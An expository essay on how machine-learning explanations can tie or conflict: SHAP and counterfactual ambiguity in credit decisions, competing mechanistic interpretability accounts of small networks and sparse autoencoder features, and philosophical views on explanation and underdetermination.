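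Mathematical results in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) imply that models that are smooth around an input tend to have stable explanations there. Unstable explanations are therefore poor evidence against an explanation method unless someone has also checked how smooth the model is around that input.

Smoothing can remove the ripples, but it changes what the method measures. If SmoothGrad averages the slope over random shifts with a standard deviation σ of 0.01, the ripples cancel and it gives a slope of 1 everywhere. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's explanations change at a rate of at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's largest gradient. Doubling σ halves this limit. The explanation becomes steadier because it describes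 a wider neighbourhood, which also makes it less specific to the exact input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable if the model isn't, and thought the answer depended on the explanation's purpose. An unstable explanation may be good enough for debugging, but someone who wants to understand the phenomenon being modeled should look for the inputs the model uses consistently, and may need an explanation that is more stable than the model. This advice seems right for the rippled model, since few things in the world have such ripples. It is riskier for the decision tree, because a bank may really treat people differently on either side of a legal limit, and smoothing the explanation would blur a real pattern.

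### Ties between counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations have ties of a simpler kind. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least £20,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £15,000 is £5,000 short. She could qualify by earning £5,000 more, by owing £5,000 less, or by earning £2,500 more and owing £2,500 less.

Banks usually look for the smallest change, so they need a measure of distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. This deviation is the median distance of people from the median person, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and £2,500 for debt:

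| Change | Total change in pounds | Straight-line distance in pounds | Distance scaled by deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by £5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Debt down by £5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| Both by £2,500 | 5,000 | 3,536 | 1.25 |

All three changes tie if the bank adds up pounds. The mixture is closest by straight-line distance, and the higher income is closest after scaling. The result also depends on whose records the bank uses for scaling. If it used students' records, incomes might have a deviation of £2,500 and debts one of £5,000. The distance would then be 2.0 for the higher income and 1.0 for the lower debt, which reverses their order even though the model and the applicant are the same.

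Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a neural network that predicted first-year law school grades. They asked what changes would have given an average prediction for a student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. Unscaled distances gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Scaling by the standard deviation gave 3.0 and 34.0, while their own scaled measure kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34.0. For another student, the unscaled version required an impossible grade average of −1.6. So some distance measures are clearly worse than others, but both scaled versions gave plausible answers.

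Criteria other than distance can select a different counterfactual. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25-year-old with an income of €25,000. The closest successful alternative is a 35-year-old who earns €65,000, while the one that changes the fewest facts is a 70-year-old with the same €25,000 income. Counting changed facts often produces exact ties, which a program may settle by returning the first candidate it found. Hinns and colleagues accept such arbitrary rules but take frequent ties as a sign that the criterion is too coarse.

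Real models have many possible counterfactual explanations for a single decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a common type of black-box model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten algorithms gave widely varying answers for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. The main agreed test of a counterfactual is validity, meaning that the proposed change alters the decision. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for choosing a single measure beyond that. Valid counterfactuals don't contradict each other, since higher earnings and lower debt, for example, could each be enough to change the same decision.

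### What more computation can settle

More computation removes a disagreement when both explanations estimate the same quantity. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the share of comparisons in which the top-three list changed fell from 49% with 100 background records to 19% with 1,600 for Give Me Some Credit. For the diabetes data, the share above the threshold fell to about zero when the researchers used all 313 training records as background. For German Credit, the neural networks still showed changes in about 9–13% of comparisons under most sampling strategies, even with every training record in the background. Its 16 inputs have 65,536 possible combinations, of which the program tried at most 1,024. Trying them all would remove this remaining source of chance too.

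Ranking two inputs that contribute almost equally can take a lot of computation. Suppose their true Shapley values differ by 0.002, and the difference calculated from a single background record has a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 records, the standard error is 0.005, so about one run in three ranks the inputs in the wrong order. The bank would need 2,500 records to reduce this to about one run in forty. For Give Me Some Credit, explaining 9,000 people with 100 records already took around 24 hours on one graphics processor. A bank might reasonably report the two inputs as equal rather than measure such a small difference.

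Fixing the random seed takes much less computation, but it only guarantees that the bank will repeat the same error. Averaging several runs reduces the error, because five runs with 100 records each are roughly as informative as one run with 500.

Averaging explanations makes no sense when they measure different things. In the linear example, the gradient for Alice's missed payments is 3 and the Shapley value is −3. A reader could take their average, zero, to mean that missed payments don't matter, which is false by either method. More samples can't make the two numbers agree. Similarly, a longer search for counterfactuals can find the nearest one only after somebody has decided how to measure distance.

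Sometimes the purpose of an explanation determines which one to choose. If Alice asks why the bank refused her and approved others, approved applicants are a sensible background. If she asks what would happen after another missed payment, the gradient gives the answer for a linear model. In other cases the purpose leaves several choices open, as with the two scalings of income and debt. Alice may know whether a pay rise or a repayment is more realistic for her, but the bank can't work that out from how much other people's incomes and debts vary.

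## Ties between accounts of a neural network's inner workings

Feature attributions and counterfactuals relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the steps in between, trying to recover the algorithm a network carries out and to find where in the network it happens. So far, the evidence mostly suggests that ties between explanations persist at this level, even though researchers can read every parameter and repeat any experiment as often as they like.

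### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that leads from inputs to outputs and supposedly does a particular job. To test a proposed circuit, researchers can delete the rest of the network and count how often the answer changes. A perfect circuit always gives the same answer as the whole network.

This test shows where the computation happens but not which algorithm the network uses. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers copy activity from one run of the network into another. Suppose a small network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Someone proposes that it first computes p = "a or b" and q = "a and b", then outputs 1 if p is 1 and q is 0, and that a certain neuron holds p. On the input (1, 0), p is 1, q is 0 and the network outputs 1. On the input (0, 0), p is 0. If the proposal is correct,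 copying the neuron's activity from the second run into the first should change the output to 0. The share of such interventions in which the network gives the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

### Thousands of perfect accounts

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one account can pass these tests. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit together and compute XOR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

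One neuron can have two interpretations. If its activity is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the activity can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts the neuron as on when its activity is at least 1 will call it an "or" gate, and one who counts it as on only at 2 will call it an "and" gate.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. They listed 56 formulas for XOR, picked two algorithms to test by hand, and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. In a single network, they found 159 placements with a perfect interchange score, including at least one for each algorithm.

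The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but only up to about four gates.

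Nobody can search a large network this thoroughly. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

They accept that such accounts may still be useful to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, and who may not care whether another account would have worked as well. But they think the current tests are too weak if the aim is to understand how the network works. Picking the simplest account is unlikely to solve this. It could mean rejecting an entirely different algorithm because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one account. They suggest requiring a causal justification for every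 part an account leaves out, or combining several kinds of test. They also consider that a unique account may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

A network's algorithm is a fact about the model, so ties of this kind don't directly threaten objectivity in Hancox-Li's sense. They threaten it indirectly when someone hopes to use what a network has learned to understand the world. If a scientist finds an "or" gate in a network and looks for a matching process in nature, the gate may depend on a choice of interpretation that someone else could have made differently.

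### A test that any algorithm can pass

The swapping test also depends on how researchers translate between the network and the algorithm. A network may spread the value of p over many neurons, so researchers usually train an *alignment map*, which re-expresses the activity of a whole layer so that p is represented separately. Most use linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activity, although the definition of the test doesn't require the map to be linear.

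Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof needs four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- no layer loses any information about the input
- some state of each layer leads to each possible output
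- the network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order

If a layer's activity contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input and compute whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can write back a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then seems to run the algorithm, even though the map is computing the algorithm's values.

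Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the second sentence starts with the first name or the second, then picks the other name. With a non-linear map, the interchange accuracy reached 100% in language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most complex map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training. The scores with a linear map followed the model's performance much more closely.

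Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that researchers should just use linear maps, but they say they can't justify this formally. Other work has also found information that networks seem to store non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

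A better safeguard may be to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the interchange accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. This check can expose a map that performs the computation credited to the network, but more than one account might still remain. Méloux and colleagues attached logic gates directly to neurons, without any such map, and still found ties.

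### Two algorithms for composing permutations

A well-known disagreement about networks that learned to compose permutations, or rearrangements, shows what it takes to decide between two accounts. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. Each network receives two shuffles, a and b, and scores each of the 120 candidates for the combined shuffle.

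Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that the matrix for a combined shuffle is the product of the matrices for its parts. On their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its hidden neurons compute the product ρ(a)ρ(b), which equals ρ(ab).
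3. For each candidate c, it multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix for undoing c and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest when c is the right answer.

The most closely studied network used two representations. The sign representation assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Scores predicted from these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's actual scores, and removing the rest made no difference to its performance. Removing the part of the hidden activity that corresponds to the standard matrix for ab raised the network's error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the error of about 4.8 expected from random guessing.

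Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and came to a different conclusion. On their account, the hidden neurons keep track of where cards go. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to some middle place, and the second shuffle moves the card in some middle place to place 5. The card from place 1 ends up in place 5 only if the two middle places are the same. A neuron can check this by addition:

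| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the first shuffle | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value from the second shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two values add up to 0 only if the middle places match. The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 can mean either a match or a negative sum. A second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output when the sum is negative, so if both neurons output 0, the middle places match. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place together identify the combined shuffle.

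The shuffles that leave a given card in place form a *subgroup*, because combining any two gives another such shuffle. For each other position, the shuffles that move the card there form a *coset* of that subgroup. Stander and colleagues also found neurons that used other subgroups.

### What separated them

Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both accounts. In the standard representation, the sum of the diagonal of a shuffle's matrix is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. The matrix account therefore gives each candidate a score equal to the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus 1. On the coset account, a network that adds up all the "card i ends up in place j" signals that agree with a candidate gives it a score equal to the number of cards it puts in the right place. The two scores differ only by a constant, so comparing them with the network's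 scores can't distinguish between the accounts.

The experiment that removed the standard matrix for ab has the same limitation. Apart from a constant, the entries of that matrix carry exactly the information about which card ends up where, so removing it should ruin the network's performance under either account.

The accounts differ over what individual neurons do. If a neuron could use any mixture of the 16 matrix entries, its input would usually take many values across the 120 shuffles. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's input took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. Only the coset account predicts this.

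The coset account also explains how neurons that can only add and set negative values to zero combine two shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication step explicitly only for 1 × 1 matrices. In the neurons that used the standard representation, their account left 12.1% of the variance unexplained. They showed that this remainder didn't affect performance and suggested it was a side effect of the multiplication. Their prediction of the scores still holds, but the evidence about single neurons favours cosets as a description of the hidden layer.

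Stander and colleagues also ran causal experiments on the properties of their proposed circuit. They write that it took extensive effort to understand why the two groups had interpreted the same setting so differently, and that confidence is very hard to reach even in a case this simple.

Wu and colleagues (2024) later offered a unified account and checked it with proofs about the networks' accuracy. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles measures its accuracy directly. A proof that uses an account of the mechanism to avoid most of that computation tests the account rigorously, because any part of the network that the account leaves vague weakens the proof's guarantee. But even a successful proof wouldn't rule out a different account that supports an equally good proof.

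### One network or networks in general

Chughtai and colleagues mainly asked whether different networks learn the same solution. They distinguish *strong universality*, where all networks trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits, from *weak universality*, where they share only general principles.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks to compose shuffles of five cards, changing only the random seed. Most networks used two representations, usually the sign and standard ones, but some used others or more than two. The networks also didn't always use the simplest representations. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence against strong universality. A correct description of one network could therefore be wrong for another trained on the same task.

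As evidence for weak universality, they reported that networks of two designs used their matrix algorithm on seven groups. For the five-card networks, they mainly checked how much of the activity the representations explained and what happened when they removed that activity. The coset account from Stander and colleagues could pass these checks too, so repeating them on more networks made the general claim look stronger without testing it against the coset account.

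The coset account also has a problem as a general claim. Stander and colleagues studied only shuffles of five and six cards. One of Chughtai and colleagues' other tasks was addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again at 0 after 112. Because 113 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one that contains only 0, so there are no useful cosets for the neurons to track. An account can therefore be right about every network trained on one task without describing how networks compose group elements in general.

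### Features that depend on the random seed

Large language models are too complicated to work out by hand like this, so researchers often begin with the list of features from a sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the list depends on chance. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

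An autoencoder stores two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back into the network's activity. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Only 42% of the features met this standard. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others.

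The features that didn't reappear weren't all noise. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an autoencoder's list of features as a useful way of dividing up a network's activity rather than a complete inventory of the features the network really uses.

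The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) was more encouraging, reporting that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller autoencoders of a different design, and that design was also more stable in their own tests. Song and colleagues reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) that careful choices of design and training can make features highly consistent.

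Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. The proportions depended on the design:

| Design | Average features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
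|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, which keeps only the strongest features | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design reconstructed the network's activity least accurately. More training improved stability, but with the TopK design, about 8% of features were still unstable after ten times as much training data.

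Removing unstable features from GPT-2 did much less damage to its predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the network's activity in every run. For example, one autoencoder might describe points in a plane using three directions, at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another uses directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can describe every point using positive amounts of its directions. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would count as shared. Both autoencoders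 would describe the same plane, but their choice of directions within it would be an artefact of the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, while the planar ones reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real language model.

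Stability across seeds is better evidence than a plausible description. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random parameters, few features remained stable, but automatic descriptions could still score well, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fix a library of concepts before training the model, so they don't have to search for features afterwards.

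However, all 96 autoencoders were trained on the same copy of GPT-2. If a feature appears in nearly all of them, there is good evidence that this copy uses it, but a GPT-2 trained from a different seed might use different features, as the card-shuffling networks did. Training more autoencoders on the first copy wouldn't show whether it does.

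## When several explanations can all be correct

The matrix and coset accounts of the card-shuffling networks can't both be right about what a hidden neuron computes. Many other ties are less serious, because the tied explanations don't contradict each other.

### Four kinds of tie

Some explanations differ only in wording. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debts are more than half their income. It could tell Alice that her debts exceed half her income, or that her income is less than twice her debts. Both sentences state the same condition, though the first may make her think of repaying debt and the second of earning more.

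Some explanations differ because they answer different questions. The gradient and the Shapley value of Alice's missed payments had opposite signs, but both were correct, because the gradient measured the effect of another missed payment and the Shapley value compared her with the average applicant.

Several explanations can also be correct because each describes only part of an interaction between inputs. Suppose a model adds one point of risk only if an applicant has both a new job and a large debt. Alice has both. One explanation is that she would have avoided the point by staying in her old job, and another is that she would have avoided it with a smaller debt. Both are true, but if she reads only the one about debt, she won't learn that her debt counted against her only because her job was new.

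Finally, some explanations are rivals, meaning they cannot all be true. One reader of the pneumonia records concludes that asthma itself protects patients, while another concludes that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that intensive care hid the danger.

### A test for rivalry

To find out whether two explanations are rivals, first write out the question that each one answers, then ask whether both answers could be true. The question should specify whether it concerns a model or the world, what the case is being compared with, and what stays fixed in the comparison. The same two explanations can be rivals as answers to one question and compatible as answers to another:

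| Two explanations | Question | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Only income matters" and "only spending matters", each from a different credit model | What does each model use? | Yes |
| The same two | Once a borrower's income is known, does her spending help to predict repayment? | No |
| The matrix and coset accounts | How does the network rank the candidate shuffles? | Yes |
| The same two | What does a single hidden neuron compute? | No |

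Phrases such as "the main reasons" need particular care. Alice's first two lists, from two runs of SHAP, contained different inputs. If each list is meant to give the three inputs with the largest Shapley values relative to all the bank's applicants, at most one can be right, unless some of the values are exactly equal. If each is meant only to give some inputs that counted against her, both may be right.

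When explanations are compatible, giving just one misleads people only if someone presents it as complete or exclusive. The bank can truthfully tell Alice that her debt was one reason, whatever it says about her job, but calling her debt "the reason" would falsely suggest that her job made no difference. Similarly, a bank that uses the rule about debts and income would mislead her by insisting that the decision concerned her debts and not her income.

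If the evidence supports two contradictory claims equally well, a bank that asserts either one goes beyond its evidence, even if it never calls the explanation complete. It would have to mention that the other claim fits the evidence equally well.

### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the context supplies two parts of the question that people usually leave unspoken. He rejects the common view that the partial explanations of an event are fragments of one complete explanation, which nobody has the time or knowledge to give.

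Which explanation is correct depends partly on the contrast the asker intends. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "why the apple and not some other fruit?" or "why did he eat it and not hand it back to Eve?" "Because he was hungry" answers only the second. The contrast can also determine whether an answer exists. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, when his brothers don't. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club had it too, and someone asks why he got paresis and the other members didn't, there is no answer. The background records play a similar role for Shapley values, since they determine whom an applicant is compared with.

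The other unspoken part is the kind of factor that counts as relevant. Van Fraassen borrows an example from N. R. Hanson about a death on the road. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen says that in a certain sense these answers cannot be combined. The planner imagines the road without the shrubbery but with the same brakes, while the carriage-builder imagines better brakes but the same shrubbery. Both can be right that the death was avoidable. The two explanations about Alice's job and debt are related in the same way, since each keeps fixed the factor that the other varies.

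On this view, even a being who knew everything would have no complete explanation of the death. It could answer any particular question about the death, but it could not explain the death without knowing which question to answer.

The best-known objection comes from Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they complained that if context can make any factor relevant, anything can explain anything. The positions of the planets could explain when someone died if the person asking cared about "astral influence". Van Fraassen can reply that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can select it. The Encyclopedia describes this reply as plausible but rather deflationary, since it offers little guidance when scientists accept a theory but disagree about whether it explains something.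 *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) also criticises the view that context fixes both the contrast and the relevant factors.

Pluralism about explanations of models doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. It needs only the claim that people's interests determine which question they are asking, which the Encyclopedia notes traditional theories of explanation can also accept. Van Fraassen's own story about a tower may need only this weaker claim. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow. In the story, someone built the tower to cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics answer that the builder's wish for such a shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. If they are right, the two explanations answer different questions, one about what causes the shadow and one about what the tower is for, and neither direction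 of explanation depends on anybody's interests.

### What context may not decide

Räz accepts that the right explanation depends on the kind of model, the field where people use it, the audience and the purpose, but he objects to letting context also decide which answers are admissible. Suppose Alice asks which applicants similar to her the bank would have accepted. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as similar, but a correct answer has to draw on facts about where the model switches from refusal to approval, and those facts don't depend on Alice's mood or the bank's preferences. Without such a limit, explanation would become subjective, one of the two threats he sees to its objectivity.

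He hopes people can eventually agree on a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, though he concedes that nobody has identified these sets. A bank that chooses which question to answer can also avoid an awkward subject without saying anything false. For example, it can offer Alice only a counterfactual explanation, which leaves out why the bank uses this model. An open question, such as "why did you refuse me?", gives her more room to ask about the model or the data.

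Explanations of the same model should have something in common even if they answer different questions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that some insights should hold across different interpretations if each is robust and faithful. For instance, the gradient and the Shapley value with independent draws should both be zero for an input the model doesn't use. If one of them isn't zero, the fact that the methods answer different questions doesn't explain the discrepancy.

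### Values in feature importance methods

Hancox-Li and Kumar ask whose questions the usual methods answer. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how gender and social position affect what people know. Its central concept is *situated knowledge*, or knowledge that reflects the knower's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a lock, which a thief sees as a frustrating obstacle and its owner sees as a source of security, though neither is mistaken.

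Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that feature importance methods contain values, such as universality, that their designers present as neutral. Designers often list properties that any explanation should have, then prove that only their method has them all, without considering for whom or for what purpose those properties are desirable. But a method that suits one purpose may fail at another. In one user study, SHAP produced explanations that fit people's intuitions well, while in another it did little to help data scientists notice obvious problems in their data.

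A more technical example is additivity, the requirement that the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. This suits a linear model, but not the model that adds a point of risk for a new job combined with a large debt. Write that model as

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

where x₁ is 1 for a new job, x₂ is 1 for a large debt, and each is otherwise 0. Alice's output is 1, and the output for an applicant with neither is 0. The inputs play identical roles, so an additive method that treats them alike has to give each a contribution of ½. But changing either fact alone would remove the whole point, not half of it, and an applicant with only one of them gets no extra risk at all.

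Shapley values and integrated gradients both give ½ and ½ here if the baseline is an applicant with neither. They agree because of a requirement that both methods share, so their agreement isn't evidence that each fact is responsible for half the risk. Levins's two population models agreed for a similar reason. Hancox-Li and Kumar want designers to treat additivity as a choice that makes complicated interactions look simpler than they are, though they don't reject it for every purpose.

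Hancox-Li and Kumar also criticise the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, which reset applicants' facts to the average and favoured interventional Shapley values. Real applicants often can't change one fact without changing others, so they think the experiment reflects an interest in the model itself rather than in its use. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a guide for applicants, but a weaker argument for observational values, which don't show what would happen if an applicant changed several facts at once.

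Their main recommendation is to judge explanations in context, with real users solving real problems. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* similarly holds that the properties an explanation needs depend on its use. Hancox-Li and Kumar go further and want people affected by decisions, particularly marginalised groups, to help design the explanations. The argument for this is practical as well as moral. An applicant who does seasonal work may know why her income looks unstable in the bank's records and recognise an artefact there, as the hospital's doctors could with asthma.

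### Does this conflict with the 2020 standard?

Hancox-Li and Kumar's paper mostly qualifies Hancox-Li's 2020 standard of objectivity. The 2020 paper had already called the search for a single set of requirements for all explanations a likely "fool's errand", and both papers object to explanations that appear more authoritative than they are. Hancox-Li and Kumar are more reluctant to speak of truth, but the earlier standard can accommodate this because it treats objectivity as a matter of degree.

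The later paper does raise a problem for the argument from agreement. Hancox-Li wanted several models or methods to converge on the same explanation. But if the designers of those methods share a background and prefer the same mathematical properties, agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, as the additive example shows. Asking people with different experience is one way to look for such shared assumptions.

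Appealing to situated knowledge doesn't settle disputes between rival explanations, though. A loan officer and an applicant may give contradictory answers to the same question about why people default. Knowing their roles isn't enough to tell which answer is more accurate, so they still need evidence about the causes of default.

### Can simplicity break a tie?

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, people often choose the simplest. Whether that is a good reason to choose one depends on their purpose. Van Fraassen distinguishes virtues that concern a theory's relation to the world, such as consistency and agreement with observation, from *pragmatic* virtues, which give people reasons to use a theory whether or not it is true. He considers simplicity a pragmatic virtue, and thinks it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

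*A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) applies this distinction to explanations of single model outputs. It classes simplicity and breadth of application as pragmatic virtues, and successful prediction of new data as a reason for belief. But with model outputs, even a virtue that gives a reason for belief may show only that the explanation is right about the model. In one of Zukerman's examples, a car is said to be acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot, and the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with these features. This figure shows how widely the explanation applies to the model, but not whether drivers would be happy with the cars.

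A bank has good practical reasons to prefer a short explanation. Its staff can check it by hand, and applicants can remember and challenge it. But these advantages are not evidence that borrowers default for only two or three reasons.

There is also an argument that a simpler explanation is more likely to be true, but it applies only in some cases. Suppose one explanation implies that defaults rise steadily with debt. Another has adjustable settings and could have fitted any of eight patterns, all equally likely beforehand. If defaults do rise steadily with debt, the first explanation gave this result a probability of 1 and the second gave it 1/8. If the two seemed equally plausible at the start, the first now has a probability of 8/9. It gains this advantage because it ruled out the other seven patterns, and so could more easily have been wrong. If both explanations had made the same definite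 prediction, the shorter one would have no such advantage. Van Fraassen could accept the argument, since he counts a theory's empirical strength (roughly, how much it rules out) among the virtues that aren't merely pragmatic.

Simplicity is also hard to define, and Räz thinks it has no formal definition. How simple a rule is can depend on how the bank keeps its records. "Approve if income exceeds debt by £20,000" uses two inputs if the bank records income and debt separately, but only one if it records the difference, even though the borrowers are the same.

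### Underdetermination

Philosophers call the general problem *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence may not determine which of several theories is true. In its strictest form, two theories agree about everything anyone could ever observe. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (2016) describes realists who want objective criteria of explanatory power for choosing between such theories. Van Fraassen opposes this, pointing out that scientists often decline to add an explanation that would make no difference to what they can observe. Newton, for example, described how gravity acts but refused to guess at its cause.

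Ties between explanations of machine learning models are usually less severe, because rivals that agree about a bank's records, or about applicants like its current ones, often disagree about other cases. In the example with income and spending, someone who judged simplicity by the number of inputs would prefer either one-input model to the slightly more accurate model that uses both. They would then prefer two false accounts of borrowers to the true one, and would still have no reason of simplicity to choose between the two.

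Better data would show that both are false. Among borrowers with the same spending, one more unit of income raises the average repayment score by half a point. The income-only model predicts a full point, and the spending-only model predicts no change. To make such comparisons, the bank needs records of borrowers whose spending is unusual for their income, such as high earners who spend very little.

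## Presenting one explanation to the people affected

Until the bank has such records, it can't tell which of its models is right about borrowers, but it still has to write to the applicants it refuses. Suppose its letter to Alice gives the reasons from the one model it happens to use. Hancox-Li thinks the letter can mislead her even if every sentence in it is true.

### How an explanation becomes a justification

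Hancox-Li's argument has four steps:

1. Alice wanted a loan and didn't get one, so she will probably take an explanation of the refusal as a justification for it.
2. People generally expect a justification to rest on real patterns. If the letter mentions late payments, Alice will assume that people who paid late in the past really are less likely to repay.
3. If many equally accurate models would have refused her for different reasons, it is unclear whether the reasons from any one of them reflect a real pattern.
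4. A letter that gives one model's reasons and doesn't mention the others therefore makes those reasons look better supported than they are.

He adds that if he asked for an explanation and got only one, with no hint that perhaps a hundred others were just as good, he would feel that someone was withholding crucial information.

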